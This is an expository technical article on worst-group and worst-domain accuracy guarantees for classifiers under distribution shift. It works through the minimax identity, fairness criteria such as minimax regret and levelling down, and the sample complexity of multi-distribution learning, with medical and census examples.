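# Worst-domain and worst-group guarantees for classifiers under distribution shift

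## What a worst-group guarantee promises

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" to a tissue slide. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly in data similar to its training data. A worst-group guarantee instead limits how badly the classifier can do on any single group in the data, such as the examples from one hospital, one dialect or one kind of attack.

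Suppose group A makes up 95% of a population and group B the other 5%, and a classifier is right on 99% of A and 60% of B. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97.05%. If the two groups become equally common and nothing else changes, accuracy falls to 79.5%. Overall accuracy depends on both the classifier and the mix of groups, and the developer often has no control over the mix after release.

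These numbers are realistic. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on its worst group. They built that dataset to provoke the failure, but it also occurs in data that wasn't designed to cause it. In *WILDS* (2020), which describes a collection of benchmarks, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues report that one classifier of land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

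### The mixture argument

A domain is a source of data with its own probability distribution D_i over inputs x and labels y, such as one hospital. A group is a subset of a population that shares some attributes, and sometimes the label as well. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, define groups as pairs of a label and an attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. A group has a distribution of its own too, and the same formulas serve for both. The error of a classifier f on domain or group i is

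err_i(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D_i.

The average error is Σ_i w_i err_i(f), where w_i is the share of group i in the data. The worst-case error is max_i err_i(f), and worst-group accuracy is one minus this error. For the population above, the average error is 2.95% and the worst-case error is 40%.

Suppose the classifier now meets the same groups in unknown proportions λ_i, which are non-negative and add up to one. Its error on this new mixture is

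err_λ(f) = Σ_i λ_i err_i(f)

≤ Σ_i λ_i · max_j err_j(f) = max_j err_j(f).

The first line holds because each example comes from group i with probability λ_i, and the second holds because the proportions add up to one. So a bound on the worst group also bounds every mixture of the groups. This bound cannot be tightened without information about the proportions, since a population made up entirely of the worst group attains it.

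This is the setting of *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019), by Mohri, Sivek and Suresh. Federated learning trains one model on data that stays on many users' devices. In their example, most of the training data comes from expensive phones, where 70% of users are technical, but most phones in use belong to a population that is only 5% technical. The developer doesn't know the final mix of users, so Mohri, Sivek and Suresh propose training for the least favourable one.

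The argument needs each D_i to stay as it was. But err_i(f) is an average over the members of group i, so it can hide large errors on part of the group, and it can change when the group's makeup changes. Suppose a group has 10% error because the classifier is always right on nine tenths of the members and always wrong on the remaining tenth. If that tenth grows to half of the group, the group's error rises to 50%, although no λ_i has changed. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give a similar hypothetical case in which a model that predicts hospital readmission has 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. That difference may not matter clinically, but for some subgroup of patients the fall is large enough to do harm. Ordinary changes are enough to move D_i. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial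 intelligence* lists patient demographics, disease prevalence, testing protocols and coding conventions among the things that drift, and all of these can drift inside a hospital that was one of the original groups.

Mohri and colleagues extend their bound to distributions that are not mixtures of the known ones by adding the largest possible loss multiplied by the distance to the nearest mixture. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the imaginary group above, taken alone, it is |0.5 − 0.9| + |0.5 − 0.1| = 0.8. The bound on the group's error therefore rises from 10% to a valid but nearly useless 90%.

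### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data the classifier is used on. In subpopulation shift, the groups stay the same and only their proportions change, as with the phone users.

Under covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. One possible reason is that Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose employment the model already predicted badly in West Virginia. The change between the states is pure covariate shift if people with the same recorded characteristics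 are equally likely to have a job in both.

In labelling shift, the probability of each label for the same input changes. For example, a model trained to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine would badly overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated, as *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out. This is labelling shift if the inputs do not record vaccination. If they do, vaccinated patients are a new kind of input. Many papers call labelling shift "concept shift" or "outcome shift". "Label shift", by contrast, is a change in how common each label is overall, and *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) measures the two separately.

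A fall in accuracy is not enough to identify its cause. The nine points lost in Maryland could also come from labelling shift, with similar people having different job chances in the two states. Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland for covariate shift, and collecting new labels or better inputs for labelling shift. The two kinds of shift cannot always be separated. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of labelling shift can take arbitrary values when some inputs occur only in the new domain. For example, a hospital that never treated children has no death rate for children to compare with a new one.

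These kinds of shift can overlap. If two hospitals label identical slides differently, a change in the share of slides from each is both a subpopulation shift and a labelling shift in the pooled data. The mixture argument covers this change, but not a change in how one of the hospitals labels its slides.

### Known domains, unlisted groups and unseen domains

So far the maximum has been over a fixed collection of groups or domains. The value of a guarantee depends heavily on which collection that is, and three promises that sound alike need to be distinguished.

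The weakest guarantee is for a known list of domains. The learner has samples from k domains, say k hospitals, and must produce one classifier with a small error on each. This problem is called multi-distribution learning, and Peng (2023) studies it in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*. The guarantee holds for the k hospitals and for mixtures of them, but it holds for another hospital only if that hospital's data resemble such a mixture.

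A different guarantee covers groups that nobody has listed in advance. The data may all come from one population, but the classifier may do badly on a combination of attributes that no one thought to check, such as elderly diabetic women at rural clinics. The guarantee can't cover every subset, because the examples that the classifier gets wrong form a subset with 100% error. Someone therefore has to restrict the family of groups. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, fix a collection of groups that may overlap and whose number may be exponential in the number of features. Singh and colleagues, who test for harm rather than train a classifier to avoid it, consider only subgroups above a minimum size.

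Last, there are domains never sampled at all, like the hospital that buys the system next year. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, suppose that training domains and future domains are random draws from one distribution P over domains, and ask for a classifier f with

Pr[err_D(f) ≤ τ] ≥ 1 − γ, for a new domain D drawn from P.

Here τ is the error that the user will tolerate, and γ is the fraction of domains on which the classifier may exceed it. The guarantee therefore covers nearly all domains. It is still much stronger than a low average error across domains. Dwork and colleagues note that a classifier with an average error of 0.25 could make no mistakes on three quarters of the domains and get every example wrong on the rest.

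The error measure used in experiments tends to change with the setting. According to Koh and colleagues, researchers typically minimise the largest error over domains when all the test domains occurred in training, but the average error when the test domains are new. A reported success on new hospitals may therefore mean only that the average error was low. The term "subpopulation shift" can also mislead. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts the case where an attribute has no training examples as a basic type of subpopulation shift. This case belongs with the unseen domains, because no bound on the sampled groups extends to a group without samples.

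### Absolute and relative targets

An absolute target is a fixed number, such as an error of at most 10% on every domain. A hospital would like this guarantee in a contract, but whether it is achievable depends on each domain's Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can reach with the information in the inputs. If even one domain has a Bayes error of 15%, no classifier can meet the 10% target. Suppose that three in ten patients with identical records return to hospital within a month. The best prediction for these patients is the more probable label, "no return", which is wrong 30% of the time. More training data would not reduce this error; only more informative inputs would.

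A relative target is instead an error close to the best that any classifier in a specified set can achieve. This set is the hypothesis class H, which contains the classifiers that a learner may choose from or is compared with. For example, H could be every straight-line boundary between two kinds of point, or every setting of the weights in one neural network. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches H for the classifier with the lowest average error or loss on the pooled training data. For the 95/5 population, ERM would accept a change that gains one point of accuracy on group A and loses fifteen on group B, because 0.95 × 1 is more than 0.05 × 15.

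Relative targets for the worst case come in two versions. Peng compares the worst-case error of f with the best worst-case error in the class:

max_i err_i(f) ≤ min_{h in H} max_i err_i(h) + ε.

Rothblum and Yona compare f, on each group g separately, with whichever classifier in H is best for that group:

err_g(f) ≤ min_{h in H} err_g(h) + ε, for every g.

Suppose the lowest error in H is 2% on group A and 30% on group B. A classifier with 30% error on both groups meets the target in Peng's form, since no classifier in H can bring the worst case below 30%, but it misses the group-by-group target by 28 points on A. There may be no single classifier in H that meets the group-by-group target, so *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) lets the learner choose a predictor from outside H.

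Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, argue for comparing a learner with the best one on each domain, using a small example about estimating a number. One distribution always yields 0.1, and the other yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must use a single estimate for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and is scored by squared error. The worst-case error is 0.29 for the estimate 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, so a learner who minimises it picks 0.6. But 0.25 of the error on the second distribution comes from randomness that no estimate can remove. Regret is the excess error over the better of the two estimates on each distribution. The worst-case regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so a learner who minimises regret picks 0.3.

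Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favors worst-case error over worst-case regret. On two distributions, candidate A has errors of 0 and 1, candidate B has 0.5 and 0.9, and candidate C has slightly over 0.5 and 0.4. Worst-case regret selects B because its error on the first distribution is slightly lower than C's. Worst-case error selects C, which has less than half of B's error on the second distribution, and Agarwal and Zhang call this arguably the right choice. A regret target prevents noise in one group from driving the choice of classifier at another group's expense. It does not protect a group for which every available classifier is bad, even though absolute error is what matters to a patient in that group.

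### How much data a target takes

Theorems about learning usually treat two cases. In the realisable case, some classifier in H has zero error on every domain in question. Absolute and relative targets then coincide, since close to the best means close to zero. In the agnostic case no perfect classifier need exist, and the learner has to get near the best one in H, however good or bad that is. (The "agnostic" in the title by Mohri and colleagues refers to something else, ignorance of the mixture proportions.)

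The sample complexity of a problem is the number of labelled examples needed to reach a stated error with a stated probability. It grows with the richness of H. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. The rules "raise an alarm if the blood pressure is above t", one for each threshold t, have d = 1. They can give a single patient either label, but with two patients, say at 120 and 150, no threshold raises an alarm for the first and not for the second. Rules of the form "raise an alarm if the blood pressure is between s and t" have d = 2, because they can label two patients in all four ways but cannot raise an alarm for the outer two of three patients without also raising one for the middle patient.

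For one domain, the number of examples needed grows roughly as d/ε in the realisable case and as d/ε² in the agnostic case. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 1,000 examples in the realisable case and 100,000 in the agnostic case. In the agnostic case, ε limits only how much the learner's error exceeds that of the best classifier in H. If the best classifier in H for some hospital has a 20% error there, the learner's error there will be at least 20%, even with unlimited data.

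## The best worst-case error when every distribution is known

If a learner knows the distribution of every domain exactly and has unlimited computing power, there is no sampling error. Any remaining worst-case error comes from the domains themselves or from limits on the hypothesis class. This error can still be large, because two domains may require different labels for the same input.

### Two hospitals that label differently

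Two hospitals see the same mix of patients. They give the same label to 70% of the inputs and opposite labels to the other 30%, and neither hospital ever labels the same input in two ways. On a disputed input, any prediction is right for one hospital and wrong for the other. Every classifier f therefore satisfies

err_1(f) + err_2(f) ≥ 30%,

so its larger error is at least 15%. A classifier reaches 15% on both if it is right on the undisputed inputs and follows each hospital on half of the disputed ones.

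If hospital 1 supplies 90% of the data, ERM predicts hospital 1's label on every disputed input. Its error is 0% on hospital 1 and 30% on hospital 2, so its average error is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 30% = 3%. A classifier with 15% error on both hospitals halves the worst-case error, but its average error is 15%, five times as large as ERM's.

On a graph with the error at hospital 1 on the horizontal axis and the error at hospital 2 on the vertical axis, the best achievable pairs form a straight line from (0%, 30%) to (30%, 0%). No classifier lies below the line, and those above it also make mistakes on undisputed inputs. Along the line, each percentage point of error removed at hospital 2 adds one at hospital 1 and raises the average error by 0.8 points. The average error is lowest at the top end of the line, and the worst-case error is lowest at the midpoint.

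A worst-case guarantee does not always raise the average error this much. Suppose the disputed inputs are of two kinds, P and Q. At hospital 1, 5% of patients are of kind P and 25% of kind Q, while at hospital 2, 25% are of kind P and 5% of kind Q. A classifier that follows hospital 2 on P and hospital 1 on Q has an error of 5% at both. The curve now bends sharply towards the origin, from (0%, 30%) through (5%, 5%) to (30%, 0%), and the average error rises only from 3% to 5% while the worst-case error falls from 30% to 5%. How much a worst-case guarantee raises the average error depends on the shape of this curve, not only on the amount of disagreement.

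A classifier on the curve is Pareto optimal, meaning no other classifier is at least as good for every group and better for one. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) show in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that if the loss and the hypothesis class are convex, every Pareto-optimal classifier minimises some weighted average of the group losses. Convexity here means, roughly, that blending two classifiers in the class gives another one in the class, with a loss no higher than the same blend of their losses. Training for the worst case then means finding the right weights.

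### The minimax identity

Let λ be a set of mixture proportions for k domains, and let B(λ) be the Bayes error of the mixture, that is, the minimum over f of Σ_i λ_i err_i(f). Let f range over randomised classifiers, which draw a classifier at random for each prediction and whose error is the expected error. Then

min_f max_i err_i(f) = max_λ B(λ).

The lowest possible worst-case error equals the highest Bayes error of any mixture of the distributions. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) states this theorem for statistical decisions in general and takes it from a 1967 textbook by Thomas Ferguson.

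For the two hospitals with identical patients, the best prediction on a disputed input is the label from the hospital with more weight, so B(λ) = 30% × min(λ_1, λ_2). B(λ) is 3% for the 90/10 mixture, the same figure ERM reached, and peaks at 15% when the weights are equal.

One direction of the identity follows from the mixture argument. A classifier's worst error is at least its average error on any mixture, and that average is at least B(λ). This holds for every f and every λ, so the left side of the identity is at least as large as the right side. For example, if some mixture has a Bayes error of 15%, no classifier gets below 15% error on all the domains.

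The other direction has to show that some mixture is as hard as the worst case. Write V for the left side.

1. Each classifier f gives a point (err_1(f), ..., err_k(f)). Call the set of all these points R. Using f with probability p and g otherwise gives an error of p·err_i(f) + (1 − p)·err_i(g) on domain i, so R contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In other words, R is convex.
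2. Let Q be the set of points whose coordinates are all below V. It is also convex, and it shares no point with R, because a classifier there would have a worst-case error below the minimum.
3. A flat boundary can separate two convex sets that do not overlap. So there are numbers λ_1, ..., λ_k, not all zero, and a constant c such that Σ_i λ_i r_i ≥ c for every point r in R and Σ_i λ_i q_i ≤ c for every point q in Q.
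4. None of the λ_i is negative. Coordinates in Q can run down to minus infinity, and a negative λ_i would push the sum for Q above c. Rescaling makes the λ_i add up to one, so they are mixture proportions.
5. Q contains points arbitrarily close to (V, ..., V), where the weighted sum is V. Hence c ≥ V, every classifier has an average error of at least V on the mixture λ, and B(λ) ≥ V.

Statisticians call this λ the least favourable mixture. Knowing it does not determine which classifier to use. With equal weights on the two hospitals, every classifier that is right on the undisputed inputs has an average error of 15%, including the one with errors of 0% and 30%. A developer who rebalances the training data to 50/50 and runs ERM may end up with that classifier.

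Step 1 relies on randomisation. If all the disputed patients have the same record, say a blank form, a deterministic classifier must give them all the same label, and its worst-case error is 30%. Tossing a coin for each of them gives an expected error of 15% at both hospitals. The random choice must be made again for each patient. In *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024) describe k domains and k classifiers, where classifier i is always wrong on domain i and always right on the others. Choosing a classifier at random for each prediction gives an expected error of 1/k on every domain, but a developer who draws one classifier and uses it for every prediction has a worst-case error of 100%.

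With many inputs, a deterministic classifier can often come close to the randomised optimum, but finding it may be infeasible with limited computing power. Larsen and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no polynomial-time method always produces a usable deterministic classifier whose worst-case error is near the best in the class, even if the method knows all the distributions. Their proof uses pairs of domains that give opposite labels to the same set of points. The best classifier for one pair assigns each label to half of the points in its set, and it is hard to find a single labelling that splits many overlapping sets evenly. This difficulty does not arise when every domain has the same label probabilities for each input.

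The identity also requires a finite list of domains or some substitute condition. Duanmu and colleagues repeat a counterexample in which a learner and an opponent each name a fraction 1/n, and whoever names the smaller one wins a point from the other. An opponent who knows the learner's random rule can name a fraction smaller than almost any the rule will draw, bringing the learner's expected loss arbitrarily close to 1. A learner who knows the opponent's distribution can likewise bring the loss arbitrarily close to −1. The two sides of the identity are therefore 1 and −1. Equality still holds for many infinite families under extra conditions. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) proves equality for a closed, convex set of distributions when there are finitely many inputs and labels, the loss is bounded, and one further technical condition holds.

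The hardest mixture may also be harder than anything a particular user will meet. For a new domain with known inputs but unknown labels, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, keep the inputs fixed and take the worst case only over mixtures of the known domains' labelling rules. If 10% of a third hospital's patients have disputed inputs, the best worst-case error there is 5%, assuming that the hospital labels like the first, like the second or like some blend of them. When all domains have the same inputs, this worst case equals the ordinary one.

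### When the conflict disappears

The hospitals conflict because the best prediction depends on the hospital as well as the input. Under pure covariate shift, it depends only on the input, so predicting the more probable label for each input achieves the Bayes error on every domain at once.

Martinez and colleagues derive a formula that shows how much conflict there is in between. It applies to classifiers that output probabilities and have squared error as their loss. If group a has weight μ_a, the best prediction for input x is

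h(x) = Σ_a μ_a p(x|a) p(y|x,a) / Σ_a μ_a p(x|a).

The prediction h(x) is an average of the groups' label probabilities, and a group counts more if it has a larger weight or if x is more common in it. The loss of group a is its unavoidable noise plus the average squared distance between p(y|x,a) and h(x). With 90/10 weights on the two hospitals, h gives hospital 1's label a 90% probability on every disputed input, which is close to the truth at hospital 1 and far from it at hospital 2.

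The distance is zero if all groups have the same label probabilities, which is the covariate-shift case. It is also zero if x reveals the group, since the average then includes only one group. Including the hospital in x reduces the error from 15% at each hospital to zero. The kind of patient, P or Q, partly revealed the hospital in the same way.

A classifier cannot always be given the group as an input. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons for preferring a single classifier to a separate one for each group. People can belong to several groups at once, the law may forbid using a protected attribute in a decision, and a small group can benefit from data about the others. Only the third reason disappears with unlimited data.

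Sometimes the missing information is something other than the group. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and they attributed most of the drop to labelling shift, which they found to be common in tabular data. When they added a variable for how well a person speaks English, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7% and the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The experiment compares only two places and trains the model on one of them, so it doesn't measure the best worst-case error, but it suggests that much of an apparent conflict can come from a missing input.

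Even domains that agree on every label can conflict when the hypothesis class is limited. Suppose an alarm should sound for low and for high blood pressure but not for normal pressure. In clinic A, half of the patients have low pressure and half normal. In clinic B, half have normal pressure and half high. The class H contains only rules with one threshold, "alarm below t" or "alarm above t". The "alarm below" rule that is perfect in clinic A misses every high-pressure patient in clinic B, so its error there is 50%. The "alarm above" rule that is perfect in clinic B misses every low-pressure patient in clinic A, so its error there is also 50%. No rule in H has a worst-case error under 50%, but picking one of these two rules by a fair coin toss gives an expected error of 25% in each clinic. A rule with two thresholds, which H does not contain, would make no errors in either clinic.

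The minimax identity still holds, with the Bayes error replaced by the lowest error achievable in H on the mixture. In an equal mixture of the clinics, a quarter of the patients have low pressure, half normal and a quarter high. The best single-threshold rule misclassifies either the low or the high quarter, which gives the 25% error. So a developer who finds that lowering the error on one domain raises it on another can't tell from this alone whether the labels conflict or the model is too simple.

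### Unequal noise and levelling down

Suppose that group A has a Bayes error of 30% and group B one of 5%, and that the inputs reveal the group, so there is no conflict. Errors of 30% on both groups then count as no worse than 30% on A and 5% on B, as with Peng's relative target. The hardest mixture in the identity consists entirely of group A.

Such gaps arise easily in medicine. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) group patients by which tests they have had. They prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has had all the other's tests plus some more, the group with more tests has a best achievable loss no higher than the other's, as long as the model can ignore the extra tests. Training that keeps adding weight to the group with the highest loss may then put more weight on patients whose tests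 contain too little information for better predictions, and less on a group that could still improve.

Levelling down, a term from the philosophical debate about equality, means making one group worse off without helping another. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that much work on fair classifiers does this. In cancer screening, for example, a developer can equalise the detection rates of two groups by missing more cancers in the better-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that this harms people needlessly where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine, and does nothing for the disadvantaged group that the effort was meant to help.

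Their main target is the demand for equal performance, and there the objection seems right. Equal errors for groups A and B would require 30% on both, since A cannot improve. Diana and colleagues point out that something like this happens whenever the groups' optimal errors differ, and *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) makes the same point about unequal noise. Minimising the worst-case error is less objectionable, because it allows 30% on both groups but does not require it. The move from errors of 0% and 30% to 15% and 15% at the two hospitals isn't levelling down, because hospital 2's error falls by as many points as hospital 1's rises. One can still object to this trade-off between the hospitals because it makes the average error five times as large.

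Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equality between groups. Because this target is absolute, it cannot be set at an error below 30% for group A.

### Choosing among classifiers with the same worst case

The smallest fix is to minimize the worst-case loss only among Pareto-optimal classifiers. Martinez and colleagues call the result minimax Pareto fairness. For groups A and B, it gives the desired 30% and 5%. Martinez and colleagues also prove that no classifier with equal losses across groups has a lower loss on any group than this one.

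They tested the idea on notes from intensive-care patients, with death as the outcome to predict and eight groups formed by age, ethnicity and outcome. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 89.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%. Their method gave 76.2% and 72.6%. When they then adjusted the classifier to make the groups' accuracies more equal, the average fell to 72.4% while the worst group stayed at about 72%, which looks like levelling down. The earlier fall from 89.5% to 76.2% is different, because the outcome helps define the groups. Two patients with identical notes belong to different groups if one died and the other lived, and they need opposite labels, which is the same conflict as between the two hospitals.

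Requiring Pareto optimality rules out a classifier only if another has lower error on some group and no higher error on any other. With three or more groups, several Pareto-optimal classifiers can have the same worst-case error but different errors on the other groups. The worst group also still takes priority, so reducing its error by a tenth of a point outweighs a twenty-point increase in a group that remains better off.

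Minimax regret, the criterion of Agarwal and Zhang, compares each group's error with that group's own optimum. Errors of 30% on both groups would give B a regret of 25 points, so this criterion also selects 30% and 5%. The two criteria differ when noise and conflict occur together. If the Bayes errors are still 30% and 5%, but the groups have the same inputs and require opposite labels on 10% of them, the best achievable errors are 30% + t for A and 15% − t for B, with t between 0 and 10 points. Minimising the worst-case error sets t to zero, so B takes all the extra error from the conflict and the errors are 30% and 15%. Minimising the worst regret splits the extra error equally, which gives 35% and 10%. Both outcomes are Pareto optimal. The second adds five points to the error of A, the group with the highest error, and whether that is fair depends on whether people in A have a claim to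 compensation for being hard to predict.

Regret also requires an estimate of each group's optimum. Konti and colleagues train separate models on each group's data, measure their loss on held-out patients, and subtract a margin for uncertainty, because an overestimate would hide some of the group's regret. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) prove in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* that competing with each domain's unknown optimum also takes more data than competing with a shared worst-case target.

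Equal regret can be a much larger share of the possible gain for one group than for another. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, predicted the logarithm of income from age for full-time workers in North Dakota. Compared with a baseline that predicts the same average for everyone, using age could reduce the loss about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. The minimax-regret model achieved 82% of the possible reduction for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, for whom it did worse than the baseline. Han and colleagues propose maximising the smallest of these percentages instead, which gave 57% for both groups. This method never does worse than the baseline for any group if the baseline is one of the available models.

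The absolute amounts make the case less clear. If the possible reduction is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, minimax regret leaves both groups about 1.8 units short of their optimum. Equal percentages leave white workers about 0.4 units short and non-white workers about 4.3, so compared with minimax regret, non-white workers lose roughly 2.5 units and white workers gain about 1.3. The method also depends on the choice of baseline. But the imbalance it addresses is not rare. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping by race or sex, and found that the two groups' possible reductions were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of them.

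The lexicographic objective of Diana and colleagues still uses absolute error. It minimises the highest group error, then the second highest among the classifiers that achieve this, and so on through the remaining groups. It gives 30% and 5% in the case without conflict and needs no estimate of any group's optimum. However, it still gives the worst group absolute priority, and it is unstable. In their example, one classifier has errors of 50%, 50% and 0% on three groups, and another has errors of just over 50%, 0% and 50%. The exact lexicographic solution is the first classifier, because any use of the other raises the highest error. But if the learner very slightly overestimates the best worst-case error, an even mixture of the two becomes admissible, with errors of about 50%, 25% and 25%, so a tiny mistake about the first group raises the third group's error from 0% to 25%. A learner that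 works from samples will always make some such mistake, so Diana and colleagues replace the exact definition with an approximate one. They prove that a classifier that meets it on a large enough sample also approximately meets it on the population.

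## Learning one classifier for a known list of domains

In practice the learner does not know the distributions and has only labelled examples from each domain. Multi-distribution learning is the problem of determining how many examples the learner needs to bring its worst-case error within ε of the lowest worst-case error of any classifier in the hypothesis class H.

The obvious method is to draw enough examples from each domain to estimate the error of every classifier in H on that domain, then pick the classifier whose highest estimated error across the domains is lowest. This takes about d/ε² examples for one domain, and so about dk/ε² for k domains. With 50 hospitals, a class of VC dimension 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 40,000 examples for one hospital and 2,000,000 for all of them. These figures and the ones below leave out constants and logarithms. Between 2017 and 2023, a series of papers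 reduced the total to about 60,000, or an average of 1,200 per hospital. To achieve this, the learner must be able to choose which hospital each new example comes from, and its output must be a randomised classifier.

### The realisable case

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues introduced the problem in *Collaborative PAC Learning* (2017), for the case where some classifier in H makes no errors on any domain. Zhang and Zhou describe the 2017 method in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025). If the domains are 50 hospitals, the learner pools equal shares of data from all of them and fits a classifier with a small average error. At most half of the hospitals can have an error of twice the average or more. The learner tests the classifier at each hospital, sets aside the hospitals where it does well, and repeats the process with the rest. At most 25 hospitals remain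 after the first round, then 12, 6, 3, 1 and none, so six rounds are enough.

Each fit requires about d/ε examples regardless of how many hospitals are in the pool, because a mixture of distributions is itself a single distribution. Each test requires about 1/ε examples per hospital, so the total is about (d+k)/ε, or 3,000 examples.

This procedure can end with six classifiers, each for its own set of hospitals. To get a single classifier, the learner can reweight the hospitals instead of removing them, then take a majority vote of the classifiers from all rounds. Wherever the majority is wrong, at least half of the voters are wrong, so the error of the vote is at most twice the voters' average error. This bound is small when the average is close to zero, but it is 40% if the best achievable error is 20%, so the agnostic case needs another method.

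### The game, round by round

In 2022, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao treated the agnostic case as a game, and later work has kept their approach. One player chooses weights for the domains to make the error high, while the other chooses a classifier to make it low. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) sets up the game as follows.

1. Every domain starts with the same weight, 1/k.
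2. The learner runs ERM on the weighted mixture of the domains and obtains a classifier h_t from H.
3. The learner estimates the error r_i of h_t on each domain i from new examples.
4. The learner multiplies the weight of each domain by exp(η r_i), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Domains with high error gain weight.
5. After T rounds of steps 2 to 4, the output is a randomised classifier that draws from h_1, ..., h_T with equal probability.

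Suppose η is 0.5, which is much larger than the proofs allow, in the example of the two hospitals that see the same patients and disagree on 30% of them. In the first round the weights are equal, so matching either hospital on the disputed inputs is equally good. If ERM matches hospital 1, the errors are 0% and 30%, and the weight of hospital 2 rises to about 54%. ERM then matches hospital 2 in the second round, the errors swap, and the weights return to 50/50. The rounds keep alternating this way. After an even number of rounds, a classifier drawn at random from the history has an expected error of 15% at both hospitals, which is the best possible. But each individual classifier, including the last, has 30% error at one of the hospitals, so the output has to be the whole history.

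The proof that this works in general is short. Write OPT for the lowest worst-case error in H. The classifier that achieves it has an error of at most OPT on every mixture, so h_t, which is nearly the best for its own mixture, has an error of at most OPT plus a small fitting error there. The reweighting rule, an algorithm called Hedge, comes with a guarantee of its own. In the form that Peng uses, and with w_i^t for the weight of domain i in round t, it gives

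max_i (1/T) Σ_t err_i(h_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t Σ_i w_i^t err_i(h_t) + 2√(ln k / T).

The left side is the worst-case error of the random draw. The first term on the right is the average error on the mixtures, which is at most OPT plus the fitting error. The last term falls to the order of ε after about 1/ε² rounds of the game, or 400 rounds for ε = 0.05.

### Bringing the number of examples down

The method needs many more examples if every round uses new data. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, analyse a version in which each fit takes another d/ε² examples. With 400 rounds of 40,000 examples, the total is 16 million, eight times as many as the obvious method needs. This version needs fewer examples than the obvious method only when there are more than 1/ε² domains, here 400. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao had instead started by reducing H to a finite set of representative classifiers,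 which takes d/ε examples from each domain and adds dk/ε to the total. Awasthi and colleagues asked whether (d+k)/ε² examples would suffice, which would match the known lower bound up to logarithms. Peng, and independently Zhang and colleagues, answered yes within the year.

| Method | Examples | With d = 100, k = 50, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Realisable case | (d+k)/ε | 3,000 |
| Agnostic, equal samples from every domain | dk/ε² | 2,000,000 |
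| Agnostic, game after reducing H (2022) | (d+k)/ε² + dk/ε | 160,000 |
| Agnostic, game with new data for every fit (2023) | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 16,020,000 |
| Agnostic, game with reused data (2023) | (d+k)/ε² | 60,000 |

Zhang and colleagues get their rate by keeping all the examples from earlier fits. To judge every classifier in H on a mixture where domain i has weight w_i, the learner needs about w_i (d+k)/ε² examples from that domain. It collects more only when a domain's weight rises well above its earlier maximum. The total is therefore (d+k)/ε² times the sum of the maximum weights reached by each domain.

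That sum could be as large as k. If each of the 50 hospitals in turn took nearly all the weight, the learner would need 50 times as much data, which would cancel the saving. Zhang and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen. Under Hedge, a domain needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to go from a weight of 1/8 to 1/4, and the whole game lasts only a logarithmic factor longer than that. Since at most eight domains can have a weight of 1/8 or more at the same time, only a few can ever reach 1/4. The same argument gives too weak a bound for smaller weights, and most of the proof is about grouping domains whose weights rise together.

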